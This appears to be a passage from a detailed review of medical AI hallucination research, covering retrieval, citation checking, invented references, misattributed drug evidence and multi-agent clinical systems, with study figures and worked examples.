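The comparison between raw text and structured records is more informative, because the model had patient details to write about in both cases. The model made about a fifth as many unsupported claims with structured records as with raw text. Some of that gap may come from how the claims were checked, since a claim is easier to match to a labelled entry than to a sentence in a long note.

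The multi-step version produced more unsupported claims than the single call but missed 4% of contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment), the lowest share of the four.

### Ten questions later

Most tests ask a chatbot one question, but doctors often ask several in a row. Jung and colleagues built a system from GPT-5 mini and the 2024 European guideline on chronic coronary disease. They asked it one question, about drugs to prevent clots after bypass surgery, 100 times with no earlier conversation, then 100 times each after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 earlier exchanges on related topics. GPT-5 judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer.

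The hallucination rate was 5% with no earlier conversation and 40% after ten exchanges. It stayed between 37% and 44% as the conversation grew longer.

The main cause seems to have been the search, which used the earlier conversation as well as the latest question. With no earlier conversation, it found the recommendation to take aspirin for life after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned a passage about patients with stents who also take anticoagulants, a different procedure and group of patients.

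Some of the flagged answers may have been correct. One failed because it gave two recommendations grades that were not in the retrieved passages. Jung and colleagues call one of the grades incorrect, but the judge's explanation was only that the text did not state it. Under this rule, anything the model adds from memory counts as a hallucination even if it is true, and the model has to add more when the search goes wrong.

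The researchers also used the same question in every trial. The search probably returned much the same passages each time it was given the same conversation, so one bad search could explain most of the failures at a given conversation length. Another question might never have failed, or might have failed every time. The experiment shows that a long conversation can make a search go wrong, but not how often this happens.

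Jung and colleagues recommend searching with the latest question alone. That would work for their test question, which is complete in itself, but not for a follow-up such as "And if she also takes warfarin?" Developers can have a model rewrite such follow-ups as complete questions before the search.

### Five systems for one cancer

Comparing products that use retrieval with products that don't is an imperfect way to judge retrieval. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with five systems from 2024 and 50 clinical scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Three specialists marked whether each answer contained fabricated information, without knowing which system had written it. The last column of the table is derived from the published rates of disagreement between the specialists.

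| System | Type | Hallucination rate (95% confidence interval) | Answers flagged by two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | General model | 3.3% (1% to 7%) | 1 of 50 |
| Myelo | Retrieval | 5.3% (2% to 9%) | 1 of 50 |
| HopeAI | Agentic workflow | 5.3% (2% to 9%) | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 8.0% (4% to 12%) | 0 of 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 10.0% (6% to 14%) | 0 of 50 |

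HopeAI's workflow also uses retrieval, but adds several reasoning steps and other tools. The two systems with retrieval did better than two of the general models and worse than the third. Because the three general models ranged from 3.3% to 10.0%, the choice of base model could easily hide an effect of retrieval or be mistaken for one. Zhai and colleagues present the study as a comparison of whole systems.

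The general models may have had retrieval, since the paper says in one place that they used only their internal knowledge and in another that they could search the web. It also dates all the answers to June 2024, although OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until that September. At least one author is affiliated with HopeAI's maker.

The three specialists rarely flagged the same answer. Exactly two of them flagged the same answer in only three of the 250 cases, and all three never did. If an answer counted as a hallucination only when at least two specialists flagged it, the two models with the highest published rates would have no hallucinations.

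The hallucination rate also did not reflect differences that matter to patients. HopeAI and Myelo had the same rate, but the specialists rated 82% of HopeAI's answers as mostly or completely accurate, compared with 59% of Myelo's. Myelo recommended a drug that the manufacturer had withdrawn from the market, the kind of error that retrieval from an up-to-date source should prevent.

### Copying instead of rewriting

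One way to stop a model from inventing text is to keep it from writing the answer itself. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the model picks the relevant guideline from a list, reads it with numbered lines, and gives the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary software then copies those lines into the answer.

When software copies every word of the answer from the guideline, the answer cannot contain an invented dose, whereas a model told to copy a sentence word for word can still change it. Even a correctly copied answer can be wrong for the patient, because the model may choose the wrong guideline or select a dose without the line above it that limits the dose to patients with healthy kidneys.

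Clinicians assessed this method, using GPT-OSS-120B, on 96 questions about acute care guidelines from a London hospital. They compared it with a "safety" prompt, which asked the model to copy the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and included any safety-critical information.

| | Line numbers | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or very relevant | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Right amount of information | 62.5% | 51.0% |
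| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Unnecessary additions | 29.2% | 13.5% |
| Average length | 109 words | 45 words |

With the safety prompt, one answer in six left out something important. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the model gave the core treatment but omitted the drug that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. Neither omission would count toward a hallucination rate.

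The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the methods. The line-number prompt instructed the model to include a line whenever it was unsure, whereas the safety prompt instructed it to return as little text as possible. When the model includes more lines, a doctor in a hurry might overlook the important one, particularly with long documents. On national guidelines that averaged more than 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini with line numbers returned 441 words on average, compared with 28 in the reference answers.

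Finding no major omissions in 96 answers is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ive and colleagues compared ways of selecting text with each other, but not with a system that rewrites guidelines freely, so their results don't show how many hallucinations extraction prevents. Extraction suits questions such as "Which blood tests are essential on admission?", but it is less suited to discharge summaries, which have to combine facts from many notes.

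### When does retrieval help?

Much depends on how often the search succeeds. If it finds the right passage for a share s of questions, then

hallucination rate = s × (rate with the right passage) + (1 − s) × (rate without it)

The German benchmark gives rough values for these terms. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, none of its answers contained a hallucination. Suppose this held for all five models, the search found the right section for 92% of questions, and a failed search left the models at their unaided rate of 42%. The overall rate would be 0.08 × 42% = 3.4%, close to the 4% observed. If the search succeeded for only 60% of questions, the rate would be 17%.

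The calculation is simplified. Vollmer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to both the search and the writing, and a model may make more errors with irrelevant passages than with none. Still, the calculation suggests that a hospital should test the search before the chatbot, by running its own doctors' questions and counting how often the search returns the right passage. Most of the retrieval studies in the scoping review had not done this test.

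For guideline questions, retrieval is most likely to help when one current document contains the answer and the question can be understood on its own. Vague follow-ups, long case histories and answers spread over several documents make the search harder. For questions about a particular patient, a model needs the record, because it can't know this morning's potassium level from its training. The useful comparison is therefore between ways of supplying the record. The preprint's results favour structured data over raw notes, but they come from invented patients and one small model.

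## Do citations make an answer more reliable?

Systems that retrieve documents usually cite them. A citation could lead the model to write fewer unsupported claims, let the reader check a claim, or make the reader trust the claim more. Experiments show that citations raise trust, even when the cited sources are unrelated to the answer. Citations also make checking possible, though most readers don't check. It is unknown whether telling a model to cite sources makes it invent less, because no study seems to have isolated that effect with a measure that could detect it.

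### Does an instruction to cite change the answer?

A fair test would give a model the same questions and passages, with and without an instruction to cite, and count the unsupported claims each time. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026) came closest to this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*. They tested six fairly small open models on 500 questions from the US medical licensing exam, with five textbook passages per question. One prompt told the model to use the passages, and another required a citation for every claim.

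Pawlik and Deniziak conclude that the citation prompt gives the strongest protection against unfaithful answers, but their measure can't establish that. Their software compared short strings of letters in each sentence with those in the passages, and flagged the sentence as unsupported if the similarity fell below 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check can fail a correct paraphrase and pass a sentence that replaces "raises" with "lowers". Even with the citation prompt, the software flagged 87% to 88% of the sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, though many of them may have been supported.

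Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also often failed to follow the prompt, either giving a medically correct answer from memory when the passages didn't support it or producing phantom citations.

A citation can even be correct without having influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes how a model can answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. Such a citation could not have prevented a false answer, so when the model chooses its sources probably matters. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course* sets up a comparison between citing while writing, adding citations to a finished answer, and writing only from sentences chosen beforehand. The last approach gives the citations the most influence over the text, much like the line-number method of Ive and colleagues.

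### Five tests for one citation

Suppose a doctor asks about blood thinners for a woman who has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and a mechanical heart valve. A chatbot replies that apixaban causes about 30% fewer major bleeds than warfarin, and cites ARISTOTLE, a 2011 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The citation has to pass five tests:

1. **The source exists.** ARISTOTLE is a real trial, so the citation passes. A plausible title that no journal ever printed would fail.
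2. **The description is correct.** The journal and year are right. The citation would fail if it named *The Lancet*, or if the link led to a different paper.
3. **The source supports the claim.** The trial did find about 30% fewer major bleeds. It would not support a claim that apixaban halves them.
4. **The source concerns the right drug and disease.** It does here. It would not if the doctor had asked about rivaroxaban and the chatbot had presented the same 30% as evidence for that drug. Rivaroxaban's own main trial found about as much major bleeding as with warfarin.
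5. **The answer leaves out nothing essential.** Here it fails. ARISTOTLE excluded patients with mechanical valves, for whom warfarin remains the standard treatment. A doctor who followed the answer could expose the patient to a clot on the valve.

Failing either of the first two tests is a reference failure, and failing the third or fourth is a content failure. The fifth test catches omissions. Software can do most of the checking for the first two by searching a publication database. The third requires a person or another model to read the source, and the fifth requires knowledge of the patient and of other research.

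A citation can fail an early test, such as whether its link leads to the named source, but pass a later one, such as whether the linked source contains the information. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, had a separate category for such citations. Most reference lists help with only the first test, and not always reliably, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out.

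### Invented references

Early chatbots often gave faulty or irrelevant references. Aljamaan (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, gave six chatbots ten medical prompts and requested ten references for each prompt. The score covers six bibliographic details and the reference's relevance to the prompt, and a higher score is worse. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and Elicit and SciSpace, two tools for searching research papers, scored 1. Google's Bard produced no references. Of the 500 references from the other five, 34% had a faulty title and 62% were not relevant to the prompt.

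Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models in March 2026 for recent papers on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and diseases. They switched off web search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Each model gave 100 references, and two experts looked them up.

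| Model | Any error in the reference | Wholly invented |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The percentages are less precise than 100 references per model would suggest, because each model wrote them in batches of ten. Grok invented none of its references on raised pressure in the skull but nine out of ten on brain monitoring. Three of the 85 invented references carried an identifier that led to an actual publication, so a working identifier didn't guarantee that a reference was real.

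Search seems to have nearly eliminated invented citations. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts. It found no confirmed fabrications and three attribution errors, but it did not test whether the sources supported the answers.

### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, an automated system for the third test. They collected 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and Reddit's AskDocs forum. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. In January 2024 the researchers asked five models to answer each question briefly and list their sources. Only one of the five, a version of GPT-4 connected to Bing, could search the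 web.

GPT-4 then split each answer into individual statements. Software downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it, even if the answer cited a different page for it.

Doctors checked each stage. One found that all 100 sampled questions fitted their pages. All 330 sampled statements appeared in the original answers, although GPT-4 had missed six other statements. Three doctors also labelled 284 pairs of statements and pages. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of them on 88% of the pairs, while two doctors agreed with each other on 85% on average. As with VeriFact, the majority label is easier to match than a single doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81% to 88% of the pairs, almost the same as the doctors agreed with one another, so it judged the pairs about as well as a doctor.

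| Model (January 2024) | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The models probably made up most of the broken links. The researchers searched an internet archive for older copies of the missing pages and found them for at most 6.5% of any model's broken links. For the four models without search, between 44% and 68% of the working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search.

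GPT-4 with search still left 31% of its statements unsupported. Doctors reviewed 110 of the statements that the judge had labelled unsupported and confirmed 105, so the judge's errors explain little of that figure. A bigger reason is that more than a fifth of this model's answers cited nothing, although the prompt asked for sources, and every statement in them counted as unsupported. If those answers were of average length, they account for roughly two thirds of the unsupported statements. Among answers that did cite something, about 87% of the statements would then have been fully supported, but about 32% of the answers would still have contained at least one statement that none of their sources backed.

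The type of question also affected how often sources supported the answers. GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages but only about 30% of the Reddit questions, which are more open-ended and often need several sources. SourceCheckup did not test whether statements were true, so an unsupported statement may still be correct.

Developers have since replaced all five models. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* appeared in its final version in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. The results for OpenEvidence suggest that providing working links is no longer the main problem for a good search tool. They don't show how much the other two columns have improved, because Lotan and colleagues ran only the first two tests.

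### Real evidence about the wrong drug

SourceCheckup checked whether a page supports a statement. An answer can pass this kind of check and still fail the fourth test. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) describe answers in which a model presents the clinical evidence for one drug as evidence for another. The source is real and the model reports its findings faithfully, so the answers pass checks for hallucinations, faithfulness and citations.

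The rivaroxaban example shows how this can happen. Suppose the answer says "Major bleeding was about 30% lower than with warfarin." A checker that compares this sentence with the ARISTOTLE paper finds a match. The paper is about apixaban, but the sentence doesn't name a drug, so the checker can detect the error only if it also uses the rest of the answer to work out that the sentence is meant to describe rivaroxaban.

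Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on cases built to provoke the error. Under the hardest conditions, between 8% and 87% of answers contained it. Models with extra medical training did not do better, and some were among the worst, at up to 86.7%. Outside this stress test, in a working retrieval system, the researchers found the error in 7.8% of 740 pairs of drugs and diseases. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because less has been written about them and the search returns papers on similar drugs.

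Removing the clinical evidence that the model had been misattributing eliminated that error, but the remaining failures were all confabulations. With no other drug's results to misattribute, the model apparently made some up. Better searching alone may therefore replace misattributed results with invented ones, unless the model also learns to report that it has found no evidence.

A more promising remedy is to check whether each piece of cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. Judged against human labels, this check caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97% of its flags were correct. Caruzzo and colleagues write that no existing evaluation framework includes it. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which appeared two months later, proposes a related method that matches individual names and terms in an answer against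 the retrieved evidence.

### Accurate answers that mislead

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) address the fifth test in their position paper *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. They argue that even an accurately cited answer can mislead a patient, because the systems take questions too literally and ignore what the patient probably needs to know.

One study tested whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and Perplexity mention that a diagnosis is disputed. Given only the name of a disputed diagnosis, both systems always mentioned the dispute. Asked for the symptoms of the same condition, Google mentioned it in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. The study covered only 13 conditions, but the gap matters because a patient who searches for symptoms is surely the one who most needs the warning.

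The wording of a question also changed the sources. Wong and colleagues asked Google and Perplexity why each of 28 procedures was safe and why it was dangerous, then divided the number of pages cited in both answers by the number cited in at least one. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If the two answers cite the same number of pages, they share roughly 28% of their pages for Google and 47% for Perplexity. Questions about complications mostly produced lists. Only 4% to 5% of the answers gave statistics on how rare the complications were, and 6% to 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits.

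One question a patient might ask is whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. An answer to this question cited a source for the statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. But the same source made clear that the operation is no better at prevention than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations.

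Wu and colleagues argue that citations at least make checking possible, because readers can judge an accessible source for themselves. Without a source, readers have to find the evidence first. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, three of the four models gave no citations even when asked, and evaluating and fact-checking the answers took between 10 and 60 minutes per review.

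The reply works for the mastectomy answer, because a patient who opened the source would find the missing qualification. It works less well for the questions about safety. A patient who asks why an operation is dangerous and opens every link will read only the pages chosen for that question, and those pages may not include what the other search would have found. Wong and colleagues measured what the answers contained but not what patients concluded from them, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

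### Do readers open the sources?

Citations can't help a reader who never opens them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants clicked on references or hovered over them less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems with less accurate references.

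The evidence on how doctors check AI answers is mainly self-reported. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, most of the doctors NBC interviewed about OpenEvidence said they open its links only when they get an unexpected result. This habit would catch a bizarre recommendation, but the apixaban answer would surprise few doctors. ZoomRx's *How Medical AI Has Fundamentally Changed How Physicians Research* is more reassuring, reporting that 61% of physicians systematically compare AI output with other sources. However, ZoomRx is a market research company, and the figure appears to come from its April 2026 survey of only 70 US cancer and blood specialists. Doctors may also overstate how carefully they check.

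People left most sources unopened before chatbots, too. *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches* tracked the links in literature searches that librarians had prepared on request. Readers clicked 10% of 10,381 links to scholarly papers, compared with 38% of 88 links to UpToDate. A low rate isn't necessarily careless, since someone who receives a long list may need only a few of the papers. But a chatbot's citations are supposed to back particular claims, and a reader who doesn't open them can't check whether they do. In the study by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence's answers averaged 33 citations each, far more than a doctor could read between patients.

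### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. Citations raised participants' trust in the answers, even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad sources, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted the answers may have been more likely to do so.

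Extra attention doesn't seem to be enough for readers to spot a bad reference. In the large experiment described in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent more time on their first search task when the answer had references. The researchers expected these participants to notice invalid links, but such links did not significantly change their trust in that answer or in later ones.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which sources made people more confident in their own answers to an information-seeking task. Those who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI system, although some still relied on it when it was wrong.

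## Do panels and debates of models hallucinate less than one model?

Panels and debates usually don't hallucinate less than a single model if every agent runs on the same model. In the most direct test, combining several copies of a model clearly reduced hallucinations for only one of four models, and sometimes increased them for the other three. Teams of different models have done better, but the studies that tested them counted correct answers or harmful advice, not hallucinations.

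### Panels, debates and layers

Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a woman with a bladder infection and failing kidneys. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested three common designs, which would handle the question in different ways:

- In a panel, three agents answer separately. Their prompts tell one to act as a diagnostician, one as a pharmacist and one as a fact-checker. A moderator reads the three answers and keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
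- In a debate, three agents with identical instructions answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, an aggregator weighs their final positions and writes the answer.
- In a layered system, three agents propose answers. Three more agents each read all the proposals and write an improved answer, and an aggregator combines the improved answers into one.

The moderator of a panel is also an aggregator. In all three designs, the aggregator receives both the original question and the other agents' text, so it could answer without using that text. A single model uses one model call, a panel uses four, and the layered system uses seven.

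The panel's two-vote rule should remove a claim that only one agent invents, but it can also remove a true claim that only one agent raises. For example, nitrofurantoin, a common drug for bladder infections, works poorly when the kidneys are failing. If only the pharmacist agent mentions this, the moderator is supposed to drop it, which leaves a dangerous omission in the answer.

### When does a vote help?

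The case for several models rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the three models always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one model. The table also includes an intermediate case, where half of each model's errors are on questions that all three get wrong.

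| | One model | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Half of the errors shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All errors shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding models to a vote can't bring the error rate below the share of questions that all of them get wrong. In the middle row, going from three models to seven improves the error rate by less than one percentage point. Voting can also raise the error rate on hard questions. If each of three independent models is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

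Voting also requires answers that can be counted. Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but each agent explains its choice in its own words, and many claims appear in only one agent's explanation. Usually the aggregator has to decide which claims to keep.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often copies of one model share an error. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions from the US medical licensing exam and sampled eight answers to each. All eight agreed immediately on 746 questions (59%). The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of these, which is 13.4% of the unanimous answers and about 8% of all the questions. If the samples had erred independently, even with a 50% chance of error each, all eight would have been wrong on only 0.4% of the questions.

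Unanimous answers were wrong much more often on a set of expert-level questions. The eight answers agreed immediately on 29% of these questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A small model trained for medical reasoning did better on the licensing questions, where 6.2% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

Agreement still carries some information, since early agreement on the licensing questions was a much better sign of a correct answer than late agreement. When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved evidence and asked again, for up to eight rounds, and 58% of the answers it settled on in the fourth round were wrong. But counting votes can't separate the 100 wrong unanimous answers from the 646 right ones, and neither can semantic entropy, which gives both a score of 0.

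Wang and colleagues also instructed the model to play devil's advocate without giving it new evidence, and none of the 746 majority answers changed. When they instead gave it a neutral instruction and retrieved evidence against the answer, it changed 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Because right answers were far more common, this introduced about 23 new errors and corrected at most 12, since some wrong answers may have changed to other wrong answers. The counter-evidence is therefore better used to decide which answers a doctor should check than to replace answers.

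### Four models, three tasks

Jang and colleagues compared the panel, the debate and the layered system with a single call to the same model. They used four models: GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI and three open ones, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B. Each system had to explain its answers on three tasks, with 200 items per task:

- answering medical exam questions
- answering questions about a patient's discharge notes
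- finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries, using the collection that Hegselmann and colleagues had labelled

Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into atomic claims and judged them. On the exam questions, a claim counted as a hallucination if a doctor's written explanation or a medical textbook contradicted it, or if neither was enough to judge it. On the other two tasks, a claim counted only if it contradicted the patient's documents or another claim in the same explanation, so an invented allergy that the notes never mention would not count. The exam questions are the better test of invention, but their hallucination rate is an upper limit because some true claims are in neither the doctor's explanation nor the textbooks.

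Testing three multi-agent designs with four models on three tasks gave 36 comparisons with a single model. The task score rose in 23 of them. For example, DeepSeek's best score on the exam questions was 89.5% with several agents and 87.5% alone. The 23 include every rise, however small, and 36 coin tosses would give at least 23 heads about 7% of the time. So the evidence that collaboration improved the answers is fairly weak.

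The hallucination rate changed by more than chance would explain in 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. If collaboration had no effect, chance alone would produce about two such changes, so at least some of the 12 are real. The other 24 comparisons could also include real changes, because the judge's labels were noisy, which makes differences look smaller. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims to check the judge, and they agreed with each other on only 64% of the factual ones (kappa 0.41). The judge agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other.

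| Model | Hallucinated claims on exam questions, single model | Average change with several agents, all tasks | Average change after seeing its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | −1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 20.3% | +0.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | +1.7 points | +0.3 points |

The model mattered far more than the design. Llama's rate on the exam questions was nearly twice that of GPT-5.4-mini, and no design changed either model's starting rate by more than 5.3 points. None of the three designs was reliably best, though debate was the worst for Llama.

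An average can also hide a fall in one kind of error and a rise in another. With DeepSeek, the panel reduced the share of claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that no reference could settle from 14.7% to 17.4%. A doctor would find the unsettled claims harder to check.

In the preprint on invented patients described earlier, the multi-step agent workflow also had a higher rate of unsupported claims (21.1%) than a single call with the same structured records (8.4%).

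### More agents or a better last reader?

Jang and colleagues then increased the number of agents in each design from three to seven, using GPT-5.4-mini and Llama. The hallucination rate rose by an average of 0.5 points on the exam questions and fell by 0.2 points on the questions about discharge notes. Only one of the 12 changes was larger than chance would explain. The voting table predicts little change from adding agents when models share most of their errors.

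Replacing the aggregator had a much larger effect. The researchers kept what the layered system's first six agents had written and changed only the model that read it. For exam questions, the table shows the share of claims that a reference contradicted.

| Model that wrote the proposals | Llama as aggregator | GPT-5.4-mini as aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.1% | 3.4% |

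With Llama's proposals, switching the aggregator to GPT-5.4-mini lowered the rate from 14.8% to 4.4%. Switching to DeepSeek lowered it to 6.0%, and switching to Qwen lowered it to 11.1%. The effect was also large on the task of finding unsupported statements, where GPT-5.4-mini lowered the share of claims that contradicted the documents from 36.3% to 12.5%.

But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2% on the exam questions, so the six calls to Llama made no measurable difference. The stronger model may have answered the questions itself. A hospital with a cheap system of weak agents could improve it by buying one strong aggregator, but using the strong model alone would work as well.

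More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that Llama produced few contradicted claims when it worked from GPT-5.4-mini's proposals, although its rate alone was 14.0%. A weak model can evidently pass on good text without making it much worse. The rate was high only when both the writers and the aggregator were weak.

### Can the model use a correction?

In all these designs, a model reads text that other copies of it have written and decides what to change. Jang and colleagues suspected that collaboration helps only models that do this well. To test this, they gave each model a list of the false or unsupported claims that the judge had found in its own answer and asked it to answer again.

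GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims on exam questions by 53% and its unsettled claims by 33%. DeepSeek cut them by 31% and 16%, respectively. Qwen reduced only its contradicted claims, by 19%. Llama showed no measurable improvement. It removed most of the self-contradictions it was shown but wrote new ones at about twice the rate of the other models.

The last two columns of the table above rank the four models in the same order. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so the link is plausible but far from proven. The experiment probably overstates how well models use corrections, because the researchers re-ran only the answers in which the judge had found errors, and some of those would have improved on a second try even without the judge's list. Llama's failure to improve is more striking given this advantage.

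An agent in a debate has a harder task than this, because its input shows only that another agent disagrees, not which claims are false.

The study did not test several common set-ups. Apart from the aggregator swap, it used the same model in every role. No system could retrieve documents or use tools, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also ran each system only once per item and did not count omissions, which the panel's two-vote rule could well increase.

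### What agents do with one another's mistakes

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined the discussions between agents using MedAgentAudit, a method in which a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) checks each step for ten kinds of failure. The audit covered 14,400 cases from six published medical systems, each run with several different models on six sets of questions, three of which involved medical images. In each case, the same model played every agent, as in most of Jang and colleagues' tests.

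| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| An agent doesn't contribute the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.73% |
| The final answer relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| An agent reports an observation that the case doesn't support | 16.63% |
| The system outvotes a minority that was right | 5.11% |

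In one case, a hallucination spread from one agent to the others. An agent looking at a pathology image chose the right answer but described a label in the picture as a surgical clamp. The other agents based their reasoning on the clamp, until all of them agreed on a wrong answer. In another case, two specialist agents agreed on a reading of a pelvic scan, but the aggregator followed a third agent because its assigned role was radiology. All the agents were the same model, so that role was no evidence of greater skill.

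Agents can also agree on an answer for conflicting reasons. In one case, three agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the aggregator classified the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have assumed that three specialists had confirmed it.

Reliance on an agent's role rose from 35% of first attempts to combine the agents' views to 69% of third attempts. Several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so in those only disputed cases reach a third attempt. The increase may come from harder cases as much as from longer discussions.

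To validate the auditor, the researchers drew 20 steps that it had flagged and 20 that it had passed for each of the ten failures. Three medical experts judged each of these 400 steps without seeing the auditor's verdict. Compared with the experts' majority, the auditor missed six failures and raised 48 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.845. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of failures found, and 1 is perfect.)

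The auditor did worse on unsupported observations, with an F1 score of 0.743. That score implies that the experts confirmed 13 of its 20 flags and found the failure in two of the 20 steps it had passed. If these proportions also held for whole cases, the true rate would be about 19%, with 11 points from confirmed flags and 8 from missed failures. The 8 points come from only two steps, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower than the published 16.63%.

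Zhu and colleagues didn't audit single models for hallucinations, so their study can't show whether discussion made hallucinations more or less common. They did compare accuracy. Collaboration improved it for some combinations of model and question set, but reduced it for many in which the single model was already strong.

### Safer advice from mixed teams

The best evidence for multi-agent systems comes from a study of harm, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist at Stanford for advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. There were 4,249 actions across all the cases. Specialists and other physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient, and how much harm omitting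 it would do.

The researchers tested 31 models. Depending on the model, the advice contained at least one potentially severe error in about 9% to 22% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors and about half of all harmful errors. The 76.6% partly reflects the list of actions, because picking from it at random would have produced 64% omissions. Even so, counting only hallucinations would have missed most of the severe errors.

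In the multi-agent version, one model gives advice and passes it to one or two "guardians", which review and revise it to avoid harm. If the first model recommends an antibiotic but omits a urine culture, a guardian can add one. Unlike in the panel, one agent's addition stays in the advice unless a later agent removes it.

The five best teams of three models scored 8.0 points higher on a 100-point safety scale than the five best single models (confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1), and 4.9 points higher than the five best pairs. The best single model scored 69.5. The best team used Llama 4 Scout first, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, then LiSA 1.0, a medical retrieval system.

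Some of the gain may be luck. The researchers tried well over 100 multi-agent combinations but only 31 single models, and the top five of a longer list will tend to include more lucky results. Retrieval may also explain part of the gain. LiSA was already among the safest systems on its own, and its access to medical sources could have helped it correct the other two.

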